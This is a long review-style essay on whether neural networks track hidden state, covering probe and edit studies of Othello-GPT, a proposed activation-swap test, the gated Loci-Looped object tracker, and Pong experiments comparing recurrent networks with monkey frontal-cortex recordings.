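Most later work has strengthened the original result. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and found that all of them learned the layout of the board. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) measured how accurately one can guess the board from who placed each disc, without working out which discs had since changed colour. Linear probes for black and white did worse than this guess, but those for "mine" and "theirs" were 98.6% accurate and closed 92% of the gap between the guess and perfect accuracy, so they must have read the effects of captures.

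In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) edited several squares at once and still got almost no errors. But they tried strengths from 0.25 to 2.5 for every edit in every test case. If they scored only the best combination of strengths for each case, the result shows that a successful edit exists but is weaker evidence of how reliably one fixed edit works.

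In *MetaOthello*, Chawla and colleagues trained each network on two versions of Othello with different rules. In one variant, trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour. Directions from a probe trained on one game edited the network's representation of the other game's board nearly as well as directions from that game's own probe. The network therefore seems to use much the same format for both.

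In a chess experiment, success depended heavily on the method of editing. *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar, 2026) compared edits from linear probes with edits from sparse autoencoders, which break activations into a large set of features, few of them active at once. The linear probe edits succeeded 88% of the time and the sparse autoencoder edits 41%. A researcher who had tried only sparse autoencoders might have concluded that the model made little use of the board. The strength of the edit also mattered, as weak edits did almost nothing and edits about ten times stronger than the chosen setting made the model produce nonsense.

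The most serious complication is that the network may not have a single, consistent representation of the board. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) cites earlier work on a version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games. That version may predict a move after one opening but not after another that leads to the same board. The version trained on random games didn't have this fault. Davis and colleagues report that their chess model's activations depend on the position and not on how the game reached it.

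Suppose the ball travels straight in one run and bounces off a wall in another, but reaches the same hidden spot with the same velocity in both. If the higher layer tracks where the ball is and where it is heading, swapping that layer's state between the two runs at that point should leave both predictions unchanged.

### Can an edit create the effect it seems to find?

An edit may put the network into a state that no real input would produce. Grant and colleagues tested three common editing methods, and all of them moved activations away from their normal range. They also proved that copying some coordinates from one run and keeping the rest from another will eventually produce a state outside the normal range, for almost any shape of that range. For example, suppose the normal states fill a circle of radius $r$ centred at the origin, with one run at $(r, 0)$ and another at $(0, r)$. Combining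 the first coordinate of the first run with the second coordinate of the second gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the circle because it is $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre.

Their worked example shows why this can mislead. A small network with three units answers "A" if their total activity is above zero. Real A inputs activate the first unit or the second, real B inputs activate none, and no real input activates the third. The experimenter takes the average difference between A and B inputs and adds it to a B input. The total rises to 0.5, the same as for some real A inputs, and the answer changes to "A". But all of that activity comes from the third unit. The edit has switched on a pathway that the network never normally uses, so the changed answer doesn't show how the network recognises A.

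Other side effects may appear only when the context changes. In an extended version of the example, the edited state gives the answer "A" while a separate context signal is below 0.75 and a third answer, "C", above that level. An unedited network wouldn't answer "C" until the signal reached 1. An experimenter who tested only signals below 0.75 would miss this side effect.

Some unusual states are harmless. Grant and colleagues call a change harmless if the later layers ignore it, at least when the claim is about the network's overall behaviour. They also trained edits to stay close to real states that have the intended values. In an artificial task, this reduced the distance between edited and real states from 0.032 to 0.007 with no loss of accuracy. They caution that a smaller distance reduces but doesn't eliminate the risk of activating a dormant pathway.

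The Othello results are also partial evidence against a dormant pathway. Such a pathway could easily flip a choice between two answers by accident, but it is much less likely to produce the right set of legal moves for hundreds of different edited boards. A test for a hidden ball should therefore measure something equally specific, such as the height at which the ball reappears, and not just whether the prediction changes.

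### A swap test for the hidden ball

Suppose two videos each show a ball passing behind a curtain for ten frames. Both balls are last visible at a height of 35 pixels, but ball A is falling by 1.5 pixels a frame and ball B is rising at the same rate. Ball A should reappear at a height of 20 pixels and ball B at 50. The two videos are identical while the balls are hidden.

The experimenter runs the network on both videos and records the higher layer's state at every frame, then runs ball A's video again. This time, while ball A is hidden, the lower layer reads the higher layer's state from ball B's run. If the decoder also reads the higher layer, which it doesn't in the BRIMs digit network, the experimenter must leave the decoder's copy unchanged.

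The measure is how far the predicted height $\hat{y}$ moves from the recipient's path towards the donor's:

$$\text{transfer} = \frac{\hat{y}_{\text{swap}} - \hat{y}_A}{\hat{y}_B - \hat{y}_A}.$$

A transfer of 0 means the swap had no effect, and a transfer of 1 means ball A reappears where ball B should. The numbers below are invented to show what a fairly clear positive result might look like.

| State that the lower layer reads from above | Predicted height of ball A | Transfer |
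|---|---|---|
| Its own (no swap) | 20 | 0 |
| Ball B's, at hidden frame 5 only | 24.5 | 0.15 |
| Ball B's, at every hidden frame | 38 | 0.60 |
| From another video with A's path, at every hidden frame | 20.3 | 0.01 |
| From videos chosen at random, at every hidden frame | 29 | 0.30 |
| Ball B's, at the same frames, with the curtain removed | 23 | 0.10 |

The same-path swap checks whether swapping by itself disrupts the prediction. The donor video should differ in some irrelevant way, such as the pattern on the wall before the curtain closes, because otherwise the two states would be identical and the swap would change nothing. A transfer near 0 shows that using a state from another run has little effect on the prediction as long as the ball's path is the same.

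The random swap tests for a subtler kind of damage, in which the network loses track of the ball when the two layers disagree and draws it at an average height of 35. That would look like a transfer of 0.50 towards ball B, and it would happen with any donor that disagreed. If the network follows the donor, its prediction should depend on the donor's path. Random donors reappear at an average height of 35, halfway between A and B, so a network that moves 60% of the way towards each of them should have an average transfer of 0.30. The difference between 0.60 and 0.30 is the evidence that the content of the state matters.

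With the curtain removed, the lower layer can see ball A. A Kalman filter with a gain of 0.8 that received its prediction entirely from the higher layer would have a transfer of 0.2 in clear view and 1 behind the curtain. The invented network relies on the higher layer less than the filter does in both cases, but it also relies on it more when the ball is hidden. Repeating the swap with increasing noise in the picture would give the transfer values between these two cases.

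The predicted pictures are worth checking as well as the transfer, because an uncertain prediction may contain two faint balls, one at height 20 and one at 50. Their average height is 35, where there is no ball.

Another version tests whether the higher layer keeps a running estimate of ball A's position. The lower layer receives ball A's states from three frames later instead of ball B's states. If those states contain the current position, ball A should reappear early. If they contain only its entry point and direction, the timing should stay the same. A frame counter in the higher layer would also make ball A reappear early, so only unchanged timing would give a clear answer.

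BRIMs is the natural network to test, but in the main text of their paper, Mittal and colleagues report no cut, edit or swap inside a trained network. The swap would need only the trained network and pairs of videos, with no further training.

### When the lower layer remembers for itself

In the invented results, the prediction for ball A moves only 60% of the way to ball B's path. The lower layer's own memory, which the swap doesn't change, accounts for the remaining 40%.

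This memory makes a brief swap especially hard to interpret. By hidden frame 5, the lower layer may have received the ball's position from above four times and stored it, which would weaken the effect of a swap at that frame. The transfer of 0.15 could therefore mean that the lower layer barely depends on the higher one, or that it got all its information from the higher layer and retained it well. Swapping from the first hidden frame onwards helps distinguish these cases, and in the example it raises the transfer to 0.60.

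If the experimenter replaces the higher layer's whole state once, rather than replacing what the lower layer reads, the network may also undo the change. The lower layer still holds ball A's path and sends it back up at the next step, similar to how Othello-GPT's later layers restored the original disc.

The experimenter can test how much the top-down signal could provide alone by removing the ball from the lower layer's memory. One way is to replace the lower layer's state with its state from a video in which no ball appeared, and then supply the higher layer's state for ball A or ball B. Suppose the predicted heights are now 21.5 and 48.5. They differ by 27 of the possible 30 pixels, so the top-down signal carries nearly all the information about the path, even though the intact network gets part of it from the lower layer's memory.

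This result should be interpreted more cautiously than the ordinary swap's, because the higher layer represents a ball that the lower layer has no information about, a mismatch that may never occur in real videos. If the network draws no ball, the test has failed and is not evidence for or against reliance.

The experimenter can also check the procedure by copying both layers' states from ball B's run at frame 5 into ball A's run. The network must then predict that ball A will reappear at exactly the height it predicted for ball B, because the complete state and the remaining frames determine everything the network does next. Any other result means that the experimenter has missed part of the state or made a programming error.

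### Cutting a connection and training without it

Researchers more often test feedback by training a second network without it. Spoerer, McClure and Kriegeskorte (2017), in *Recurrent convolutional neural networks*, did this with small networks that recognise digits hidden under fragments of other digits. One network had lateral connections, through which each layer receives its own previous state, and another had top-down connections as well. The researchers also tested both designs on handwritten digits with random noise. All their recurrent networks processed each still image for four time steps.

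| Images | Error with lateral connections only | Error with lateral and top-down connections |
|---|---|---|
| Light debris | 0.77% | 0.80% |
| Moderate debris | 3.72% | 3.70% |
| Heavy debris | 11.13% | 9.32% |
| Handwritten digits, no noise | 0.95% | 0.95% |
| Handwritten digits, strongest noise | 11.51% | 8.85% |

The top-down connections made no difference on the easier images and helped on the hardest ones, as we would expect if higher layers help to interpret poor input. But the network with top-down connections also had about a third more adjustable weights. Spoerer and colleagues point out that the number of weights can't explain all their results, because the largest network they tested had no recurrent connections and did badly. They didn't test a lateral network as large as the one with both lateral and top-down connections.

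A more recent comparison shows the opposite trend, with feedback helping less under the strongest noise than on clean images. Calhas and Oliveira (2025), in *Deep Feedback Models*, trained networks with and without feedback to classify photographs. On clean images, the feedback network was right 41.83% of the time and the other 36.31%. With the strongest noise, the scores were 27.80% and 26.04%, so the advantage shrank from 5.5 points to 1.8. Calhas and Oliveira say the gap narrows because both networks approach random guessing, but both were still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes.

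As in the BRIMs comparisons, both studies trained separate networks, so neither shows how much a trained network relies on its feedback. Wiping the high-level state of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model hurt its performance, which suggests that the trained solver depended on that state, but a solver trained without one might have learned to do just as well.

Cutting the top-down connections in a trained network, and also training a network of the same design without them, would show both how much the trained network relies on those connections and how much the task requires them. In the heavy-debris test, the network with top-down connections had an error rate of 9.32%, and the one trained without them had 11.13%. If cutting the connections in the first network raised its error to 60%, that network would rely heavily on connections that a retrained network could almost do without. If the error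 rose only to 11%, the trained network would already have another way to recognise most of the digits.

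## An object tracker that learns when to trust its own prediction

BRIMs has no labelled place for an object's position, so an experimenter has to train a probe to look for it. Its attention weights are also hard to interpret because they mix vectors that may differ greatly in size. Loci-Looped, an object tracker by Traub and colleagues, avoids both problems. It stores each object's position as coordinates, and a learned gate blends an observed position with a predicted one in the same units. The researchers also ran versions with a cruder gate or without the direct path for predictions, so we can compare the gate's weights with the effects of these changes.

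### One slot per object, two loops

Loci-Looped extends Loci, an earlier tracker that learned to separate objects' locations from their identities without labelled data (Traub, Karlbauer and colleagues, 2022, *Learning What and Where*). Both models give each object a slot, a set of numbers reserved for it. A slot contains a position code, which includes the object's coordinates and size, and an appearance code for its shape and surface.

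Three networks process the slots at every frame. The encoder produces an observed code for each object from the picture. The transition module predicts the codes for the next frame. It models each object's motion with recurrent layers and the interactions between objects with attention between slots. The decoder then draws the next frame from the predicted codes and a picture of the empty background.

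Predictions return to the slots by two routes. In the outer loop, the encoder receives the decoder's drawings of the predicted objects along with the next frame. The earlier Loci had only this loop. Traub and colleagues argue that it becomes disruptive when an object is fully hidden, because the encoder has to rebuild the object's code from a frame that doesn't show it. They therefore added an inner loop, in which the predicted codes bypass the decoder and encoder and go to the gate.

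Positions can be read from Loci-Looped without a probe, but the coordinates still need checking. In a test with bouncing balls, the researchers found that the code marked the top edge of each ball instead of its centre, so they measured positions from the predicted shapes.

### The gate and the Kalman gain

Write $\tilde{s}$ for an object's observed code, $\hat{s}$ for its predicted code and $a$ for the gate's value. The new state is

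$$s = a\,\tilde{s} + (1-a)\,\hat{s} = \hat{s} + a\,(\tilde{s} - \hat{s}).$$

The second form is the Kalman update with $a$ in place of the gain.

Each slot has one gate for position and another for appearance. A small network computes both from the observed and predicted codes, the object's last position and an estimate of how much of the object is hidden. If its output is $z$, the gate's value is

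$$a = \max(0, \tanh z).$$

Any negative $z$ closes the gate completely, so nothing from the encoder enters the state. An ordinary sigmoid gate would always let a little through, which could add up over a long occlusion.

Training applies a small penalty for every open gate, and the penalty is the same whether the gate's value is 0.01 or 0.9. This favours opening the gate rarely and making good use of it. The researchers also add noise to $z$ during training, which discourages half-open gates.

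| | Kalman filter | Loci-Looped |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Comes from known equations of motion | Comes from a learned transition module |
| Observation | Measurement with its own independent noise | Encoder output, which also depends on the prediction |
| Weight on the observation | $P/(P+R)$, from two variances | Output of a small learned network |
| Uncertainty | Updates a variance at every step | Has no explicit variance |
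| Cost of using the observation | None | Fixed penalty for each open gate |

Loci-Looped's lack of a variance matters most after a long occlusion, when the filter corrects its estimate sharply. Loci-Looped could learn similar behaviour, but the gate's equation doesn't require it.

### Ten frames behind a screen

Traub and colleagues trained the model on 1,000 computer-generated videos of up to seven objects moving in straight lines at constant speed. They tested it on 35 videos in which one or two objects pass behind a large screen. The objects were out of sight for 10.3 frames on average, a quarter of their time in the scene.

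Tracking counted as successful if the slot's position was within 10% of the image diagonal from the object's position when the object left the scene. This is about 58 pixels at the final resolution of 480 by 320. The object is back in view before it leaves, so this score mainly measures whether the slot still follows the right object. The mean error also includes the hidden frames.

| Model | Mean error (% of diagonal) | Successful trackings |
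|---|---|---|
| Loci-Looped | 2.6 | 96.6% |
| Gate follows visibility | 7.7 | 43.6% |
| No inner loop | 12.4 | 7.4% |
| Earlier Loci | 12.5 | 38.4% |

In the second version, the gate's value was the visible fraction of the object, so it was 1 in plain view and 0 when the object was fully hidden. More than half of the trackings failed, although this rule seems sensible. The researchers conclude that learned control of the gate is critical, but they made this change only at test time. The model had learned to take in very little from the encoder, and the new rule made it take in everything whenever an object was in plain view. This mismatch may have caused some of the failures. Retraining the model with the visibility rule would show how many.

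The version without the inner loop was trained separately, so its 7.4% shows how badly this design learns the task without a direct path for predictions. The earlier Loci also lacked that path but reached 38.4%. Its training included a term, dropped in the newer model, that explicitly rewarded keeping hidden objects represented. So the outer loop can do better than 7.4% with more help from training, though still far worse than the full model.

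These comparisons measure tracking, which the plots of top-down attention in BRIMs can't do. But they don't include closing off the inner loop in the trained model only while an object is hidden. That would show how much the trained tracker relies on its prediction at that point.

The results are weaker evidence about higher layers than they might seem. The inner loop carries a prediction from a dynamics module to a state in the same format, so it is more like a layer's memory of its own state than a signal from the layer above. The outer loop is closer to a top-down signal because it sends the decoder's drawings back to the encoder, but the version with only that loop performed worst of the four.

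### Reading the 99.2%

The model's own prediction supplied 99.2% of the state on average while objects were hidden, and 91.1% when they were visible. The gate therefore relied mostly on prediction in both cases, rather than switching from observing to predicting when objects were hidden.

The shift is only 8.1 percentage points because the penalty makes the model use observations sparingly at all times. The 99.2% reliance figure is therefore hard to interpret without the figure for visible objects. In the earlier Kalman example, the prediction was 40, the clear observation was 43, and the filter's estimate was 42.4. With a gate value of 0.089, the average for visible objects, the estimate would be 40.3.

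The observation's share, however, falls by a factor of about eleven, from 8.9% to 0.8%. The effect also builds up over time, so a shift that looks small for one frame can make a large difference over a whole occlusion. For example, if the state contains a position error, the gate has the same value at every frame, and the transition module passes the error on unchanged, then ten frames of accurate observations would reduce the error to 39% of its original size with a gate value of 0.089, but only to 92% with a value of 0.008.

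Averages also don't show when the gates open. In the researchers' plots, the position gates open mainly after an object first appears and again after it comes back from behind the screen. The appearance gates stay in use while the object is visible or due to become visible. The burst of position updates when the object returns matches a Kalman filter better than a simple switch between "visible" and "hidden".

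The gate's value is still an incomplete measure of how much the tracker relies on its prediction. The encoder receives the prediction through the outer loop, so the "observed" position of a hidden object may be largely a copy of the predicted one. The transition module also has a recurrent memory that the gate doesn't cover. Because the positions are explicit coordinates, it should be easy to shift the predicted position and see how far the drawn object moves, but the researchers don't report such a test.

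### What the penalty contributes

Becker, Traub and colleagues (2024) propose in *Developing Object Permanence from Videos* that object permanence may emerge when a model constantly predicts the next state of the world and uses observations only sparingly. Traub and colleagues tested this by varying the penalty on open gates in models that received about a quarter of the full training.

| Penalty weight | Successful trackings | Error while visible | Error while hidden |
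|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 77.1% | 3.3% | 2.8% |
| 0.000005 | 54.5% | 5.3% | 5.2% |
| 0.0000005 | 0% | 11.6% | 7.1% |

All three models had the inner loop and the gate, but the one with the weakest penalty never tracked an object successfully. Evidently, training must also encourage the model to use its predictions. The researchers' explanation is that closed gates act as simulated occlusions. When the model ignores a visible object for a few frames, the transition module can learn from the difference between its prediction and the frames that follow.

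With the strongest penalty, the position code was about as accurate for hidden objects as for visible ones, so the model was keeping track of objects while they were hidden, not just finding them again when they returned. The penalty also made the drawings slightly worse. Prediction error alone would therefore push the model to look more often, at least over this length of training.

For this reason I would not accept the paper's description of the model as learning "solely from the next-frame prediction objective". The model also had slots, a gate, a penalty for opening the gate and a picture of the background. *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (2026) places it among models that have object permanence built in or are trained for it, which seems right.

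### Black frames and a vanished object

Blacking out whole video frames tests the same ability without hiding objects behind a screen. The researchers used CLEVRER, a set of videos in which small objects move and collide, and blacked out each frame after the tenth with a probability of 20%, in both training and testing. They scored how well each model separated the objects, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

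| Model | Black frames | Visible frames |
|---|---|---|
| Loci-Looped | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Gate follows visibility | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| No inner loop | 0.00 | 0.46 |
| SAVi, another slot-based tracker | 0.00 | 0.57 |

Loci-Looped performed almost as well when frames went black. But if each frame goes black independently, a blackout lasts only 1.25 frames on average, so this tests only very short interruptions.

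A longer test used three bouncing balls. Loci-Looped received ten frames and then had to continue without input. When the balls could collide, its total position error over the next ten steps was 0.17, compared with 0.24 for G-SWM, a model designed for video prediction. When the balls passed one another without colliding, Loci-Looped did worse than G-SWM (0.20 against 0.07). The collision result is useful because straight-line extrapolation would have been enough to track the objects behind the screen, but it isn't enough when balls collide.

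The surprise test borrows a method from infant research, in which babies look longer at events that shouldn't be possible. In 11 videos, two objects go behind the screen and only one comes out. Surprise is measured as the error in the predicted picture over the area where the model draws the object. This error was higher for vanished objects than for returning ones, both when the object should have reappeared (p = 0.047) and when the screen fell over and revealed nothing (p < 0.001). The first result is weak because the test was one-sided and the 77 slots came from three trained models and a small set of videos.

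When the object failed to appear, the model tended to keep its estimate of the object's position behind the screen until the screen fell. Constant motion would have carried the object into view, so its absence from the frame must have changed the estimate. This fits the definition of a belief better than successful tracking does, because the state responded to new evidence and shaped the predicted picture. The training videos contained no objects that vanished permanently.

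### Longer occlusions and newer gates

The original scenes are very simple, and Loci-Looped does much less well on harder ones. Shamsian, Kleinfeld and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Object Permanence from Video*, created a test called LA-CATER, in which a small golden ball may be occluded by another object, contained under an object that stays still, or carried along inside one that moves. Paudel, Chhatkuli and colleagues (2026), in *iSEE*, ran Loci-Looped on it and scored the share of hidden frames on which the predicted box sufficiently overlapped the true one. These are the results with a static camera:

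| Method | Occluded | Contained | Carried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loci-Looped | 56.6% | 49.9% | 32.9% |
| Ball's last visible position | 57.8% | 56.8% | 41.9% |
| iSEE | 80.5% | 84.2% | 78.7% |

Loci-Looped did no better than a guess that the ball had stayed where it was last seen. That position came from the iSEE model, so part of the gap could be due to Loci-Looped losing the ball while it was still visible. Loci-Looped clearly beat the guess on contained and carried balls when the camera moved, although camera motion also makes a fixed position in the picture a poor guess.

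Loci-Looped scored higher than the last visible position on short occlusions but lower on long ones. For occlusions of up to 25 frames, it scored 69.3%, compared with 63.9% for the last visible position. For those of 100 frames or more, it scored 37.1%, compared with 48.1%. Loci-Looped reads every second frame in this test, so the short occlusions last at most about twelve of its steps, close to the 10.3 frames of the original experiment. While the gate is closed, nothing corrects errors in the prediction, so the prediction gets worse the longer Loci-Looped relies on it.

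Two newer models also use gates, with different fallbacks. *TSA* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same update as Loci-Looped, but $1-a$ multiplies the slot's previous state instead of a prediction. The slot therefore retains information about a hidden object but doesn't track its movement. In the paper's plotted examples, the gate's value drops to nearly zero when an object disappears and rises again when it returns, while slots for visible objects stay active. The gate switches much more clearly than in Loci-Looped, partly because a second penalty discourages intermediate values.

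Nguyen and colleagues also found that the gate was of little use without a penalty, because about 80% of its values stayed above 0.8 and the slots kept updating whether or not their objects were visible. On real videos with heavy occlusion, a combined score for detecting objects and keeping their identities was 7.9 without the penalties and 39.4 with them. Two quite different trackers thus needed an explicit incentive in training to learn to stop updating from the frame.

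Paudel and colleagues used a fixed rule instead of a learned gate. Their model compares the attention a slot receives from the picture with that slot's earlier maximum. When the attention near the object's last location falls below half of that maximum, the model freezes the slot's appearance. It starts updating the appearance again once the attention anywhere in the frame exceeds 90% of the maximum. A separate module, which learns only from where objects reappear, keeps moving the position by following whatever is now where the object disappeared, such as the cone that covers it.

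Adding the freezing rule to an existing tracker raised the share of objects that returned to their original slot from 32.2% to 77.6%, but the score for locating objects while they were hidden rose only from 6.6% to 19.6%. Other changes brought the location score to 30.1%, and the module that moves the position then raised it to 80.9%. Ignoring the picture at the right times was enough to keep most objects' identities, but locating a hidden object also required a good prediction of where it had gone.

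## Networks and monkeys that intercept a hidden ball

Loci-Looped tracks hidden objects, but its designers built in a place to store each object's position and a loop to update it. In *Recurrent neural networks with explicit representation of dynamic latent variables*, Rajalingham, Piccato and Jazayeri (2022) asked whether players who only have to catch a hidden ball also track it. Humans, monkeys and recurrent networks played a version of Pong that they could win without tracking the ball.

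A ball crosses the screen from left to right at constant speed and may bounce once off the top or bottom wall. The player moves a paddle up and down along the right edge to meet it. The ball is in view for about 1.2 seconds, then spends about 0.9 seconds behind a large occluder that covers the rest of its path.

### Catching the ball without following it

The ball's initial position and velocity determine where it will arrive. Suppose it starts at height $y$, a horizontal distance $D$ from the paddle, with horizontal speed $v_x$ and vertical speed $v_y$. It arrives after a time $D/v_x$, so without walls its final height would be

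$$u = y + v_y \frac{D}{v_x}.$$

If $u$ is above the top wall, which is at height $H$, the ball bounces and arrives at $2H-u$ instead. For example, a ball that starts at height 5, rises at 8 units a second and moves right at 10 units a second takes 2 seconds to travel 20 units to the right. That gives $u=5+8\times 2=21$, so with the top wall at height 20, the ball arrives at $2\times 20-21=19$.

A player who has seen the ball move can make this calculation once and keep the paddle at the calculated position. A network can learn to approximate the formula. Both methods would still work if the ball bounced, unlike straight-line extrapolation. Neither would require representing the ball's position at any moment while it is hidden.

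Researchers have proposed a similar shortcut for people. *Filling gaps in visual motion for target capture* (Bosco, Delle Monache and colleagues, 2015) reviews how people intercept hidden objects and describes an early theory that when the object disappears, the observer estimates its arrival time and then counts down. The theory can explain responses to objects coming straight at the observer, but it works poorly for objects moving sideways, as the ball does here.

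### Two hundred errors

Catching the ball reveals little about how a player does it, so Rajalingham and colleagues compared the players' mistakes. For each of 200 combinations of starting position and velocity, they measured how far above or below the ball the paddle ended up on average, which gave every kind of player a list of 200 errors. Twelve humans covered the combinations between them, and two monkeys played all of them.

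Simply subtracting the ball's true final height from the paddle's would have made any two players look alike. Even players who moved at random would both seem to aim too low whenever the ball ended high. The researchers therefore removed the part of the paddle's position that a straight-line fit to the true height could predict, and compared what remained. They also corrected for noise:

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{r(m,h)}{\sqrt{r(m,m)\,r(h,h)}}.$$

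Here $r(m,h)$ is the correlation between the monkeys' errors and the humans', and $r(m,m)$ and $r(h,h)$ are the correlations between two halves of each group's own trials. The result was 0.89. Two more humans, who played with a slightly smaller paddle, scored 0.95 against the original twelve, which gives a rough ceiling.

The monkeys also learned quickly. They played well in their first session with the occluder, and after practising 50 of the combinations, they did equally well on their first attempts at the other 150, so they probably had not memorized their responses. But the new combinations came from the same range as the old ones, so a learned formula would have worked on them too.

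### Four ways to train a network

The researchers then trained several hundred small recurrent networks, most with 10 or 20 units, to output a paddle position from the frames. Training used up to 212,480 combinations, excluding the 200 used for testing. No network learned from human or monkey behaviour.

One group learned only to put the paddle in the right place at the end. A second group also had to report the ball's position while it was visible. The other two groups had to report it throughout, including while it was hidden. One of these used the same linear readout for both periods, and the other used a separate readout for each.

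To compare all the networks, the researchers fitted a new linear probe to each one after training. The probe learned to predict the ball's position from the network's activity in both the visible and hidden periods, but they scored it only on the hidden period. The score is the average error, so a low score means the hidden position is easy to decode at each step.

A network's task performance explained 1% of the variance in how similar its mistakes were to humans' and almost none of the variance in how similar they were to monkeys'. The probe's error explained 36% of the variance for humans and 39% for monkeys, or 44% and 43% after the researchers accounted for performance. Decodable tracking therefore predicted similarity far better than performance did, although more than half of the variance remained unexplained.

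Tracking a ball also tends to make a network's activity change slowly and smoothly, which might instead have explained the networks' similarity to humans. To check this, the researchers trained more networks to play the game with slow, smooth activity but without reporting the ball's position. The errors of these networks were more human-like than those of networks trained only on the end point, but less human-like than those of networks trained to track. Across all the networks, decodability still explained 28% of the variance in similarity to humans after the researchers accounted for the speed, smoothness and complexity of the activity.

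### Why similar mistakes are weak evidence of tracking

A probe will be able to decode the hidden position from a network trained to report it, so the probe's success is unsurprising. More interestingly, this training also made the network's mistakes more human-like, even though nothing in the training rewarded that.

Training the networks to track the ball also changed how often they received a target. The networks trained only on the end point received a target for the paddle at the beginning and end of each trial. Those trained to track also received a target at every step. A useful control would be to train networks to report something else at every step, such as the ball's last visible position. If their mistakes were equally human-like, the extra training signal would be responsible rather than the tracking.

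The mistakes themselves also have an explanation that doesn't involve tracking. Humans and monkeys erred more when the ball moved a long way up or down behind the occluder, as if they expected it to stay near its last visible height. The researchers could describe this with a simulation that multiplies the vertical speed by a constant $w$ at every step and adds noise. For a ball that doesn't bounce, with $v_y$ as the vertical movement per step, the average height after $k$ hidden steps is

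$$y_0 + \underbrace{w v_y + \dots + w v_y}_{k\ \text{steps}} = y_0 + w v_y k.$$

The right-hand side is a single calculation from the last visible position $y_0$. A player who underestimated the vertical speed would make the same average error using this shortcut as simulating every step. The case for tracking therefore depends on the comparison between networks. All of them could have learned this bias from the same training videos, but the networks whose activity could be decoded to find the hidden ball's position resembled humans most.

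### Recordings from the frontal cortex

Behaviour can't show which method the monkeys used. *Dynamic tracking of objects in the macaque dorsomedial frontal cortex* (Rajalingham, Sohn and Jazayeri, 2025) therefore reports recordings from 1,889 neurons in two monkeys as they played the game. The dorsomedial frontal cortex (DMFC), where the neurons were recorded, is near the top of the brain and contributes to timing and the control of movement. The monkeys played 79 of the original combinations, 26 of them with a bounce.

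The researchers averaged each neuron's activity over repeated trials and reduced the activity of all the neurons to 50 shared patterns. They then trained a linear probe, which neuroscientists call a decoder, to predict the ball's position from those patterns. They trained it on half the combinations and tested it on the rest. Its predictions correlated with the true position at 0.97 horizontally and 0.83 vertically.

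The vertical result is the more informative one, because elapsed time alone predicts much of the horizontal position.

A single decoder with fixed weights worked about equally well whether the ball was visible or hidden. The researchers conclude that the area uses a common code for both, but their main analysis trained the decoder on both periods. A decoder trained this way would also work if the codes were completely separate. One group of neurons could signal the ball's position only while it is visible and another only while it is hidden, and the decoder would add the two signals. Training the decoder on visible balls and testing it on hidden ones would be a stricter test.

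Robinson, Grootswagers and colleagues (2020), in *Overlapping neural representations for the position of visible and imagined objects*, ran a similar test on humans with scalp electrodes. They trained decoders on brain activity recorded while a black disc flashed in random order at six positions on a circle. Then the disc moved around the circle in regular steps and disappeared, and participants imagined it continuing. The same decoders could read the imagined positions, though the signal was much weaker and had different timing. Eye movements are an unlikely explanation, because participants kept their eyes on the centre and the training flashes came in random order. The experiment shows that seen and imagined positions can share a neural code. But participants were told to imagine the disc, and a tone marked each step, whereas the monkeys' game tests whether a player tracks the ball without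 being told to.

Another limitation is that the monkey recordings were averaged over trials. If the monkey's estimate jumped from the ball's last visible position to its end point at a different moment in each trial, the average would still move smoothly between the two. Decoding the position on single trials, from many neurons recorded at once, could distinguish such jumps from continuous tracking.

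### Eyes and hands

The monkeys could move their eyes freely, and their gaze stayed fairly close to the hidden ball, though it occasionally jumped to the paddle or elsewhere. The recorded region probably included the supplementary eye field, which is involved in eye movements. A decoder might therefore pick up where the monkey was looking, or where it was moving its hand, instead of where the ball was.

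Rajalingham and colleagues dealt with this in two ways. For each neuron, they compared a model that used the ball, eyes and hand with one that used only the eyes and hand:

$$U_{\text{ball}} = R^2_{\text{ball, eye, hand}} - R^2_{\text{eye, hand}}.$$

The difference is the share of the neuron's activity that only the ball's position and motion can explain. On average, this share was larger than the corresponding share for the eyes or the hand, both while the ball was visible and while it was hidden. After the linear effects of eye movements, hand movements and elapsed time were removed from the decoder's results, their correlation with the ball's position stayed above 0.6.

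This is good evidence that eye and hand movements don't account for the whole signal. But the recorded movements may not capture everything the monkey was preparing to do, and a linear correction can leave nonlinear effects in the signal. The researchers suggest making the monkeys keep their eyes still while the ball is hidden. That would be a cleaner control, but it might change how the monkeys play, since Bosco and colleagues report that people often predict hidden motion better when they can follow the object with their eyes.

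### Networks compared with neurons

The researchers next compared the neurons with networks they had built before making the recordings. A network's units don't correspond to particular neurons, so the researchers measured how much activity differed between every pair of moments while the ball was hidden, both in the brain and in each network. A network resembles the brain by this measure if the same pairs of moments are similar in both.

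| What the network had to report during training | Average end-point error (degrees of visual angle) | Variance in similarity to the brain explained by decodability, within the group |
|---|---|---|
| End point only | 1.72 | 31% |
| Also the visible ball's position | 1.88 | 32% |
| Also the position throughout, one readout | 2.25 | 51% |
| Also the position throughout, two readouts | 2.02 | 65% |

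Across all the networks, the decodability of the ball's hidden position explained 52% of the variance in similarity to the monkeys' brains. Within the first group, too, networks with a more decodable hidden position tended to resemble the brains more. The training target can't explain this, because none of the networks in that group had to report the ball's position.

The errors in the table also make it unlikely that the tracking networks resembled the brain just because they played well. They played slightly worse than the other networks, and the two monkeys, with errors of 1.02 and 0.84 degrees, did better than the average of every network group.

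Networks with one readout and networks with two matched the neurons about equally well, so the comparison doesn't show whether the brain has one code for both visible and hidden balls or separate codes for each.

### Networks that had never seen the game

Nayebi, Rajalingham and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Foundations of Mental Simulation*, added a small recurrent module to existing vision networks to predict how the vision network's internal description of a scene will change. They trained the module on computer-generated videos of everyday events, such as objects falling or rolling, and never trained the network on the ball's position. The combined network then received the visible part of each Pong trial as input, and the module ran forward by itself while the ball was hidden.

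The researchers fitted a linear map from each network's activity to the neurons' activity and scored the map's predictions on unseen data. The scores are correlations, written as percentages.

| Source of the prediction | Score |
|---|---|
| Two vision networks trained on first-person video, last visible frame only | 19% and 25% |
| The same two networks with the prediction module | 46–49% |
| Vision networks trained on still images, with the module | at most 30% |
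| The ball's true hidden position | 51% |
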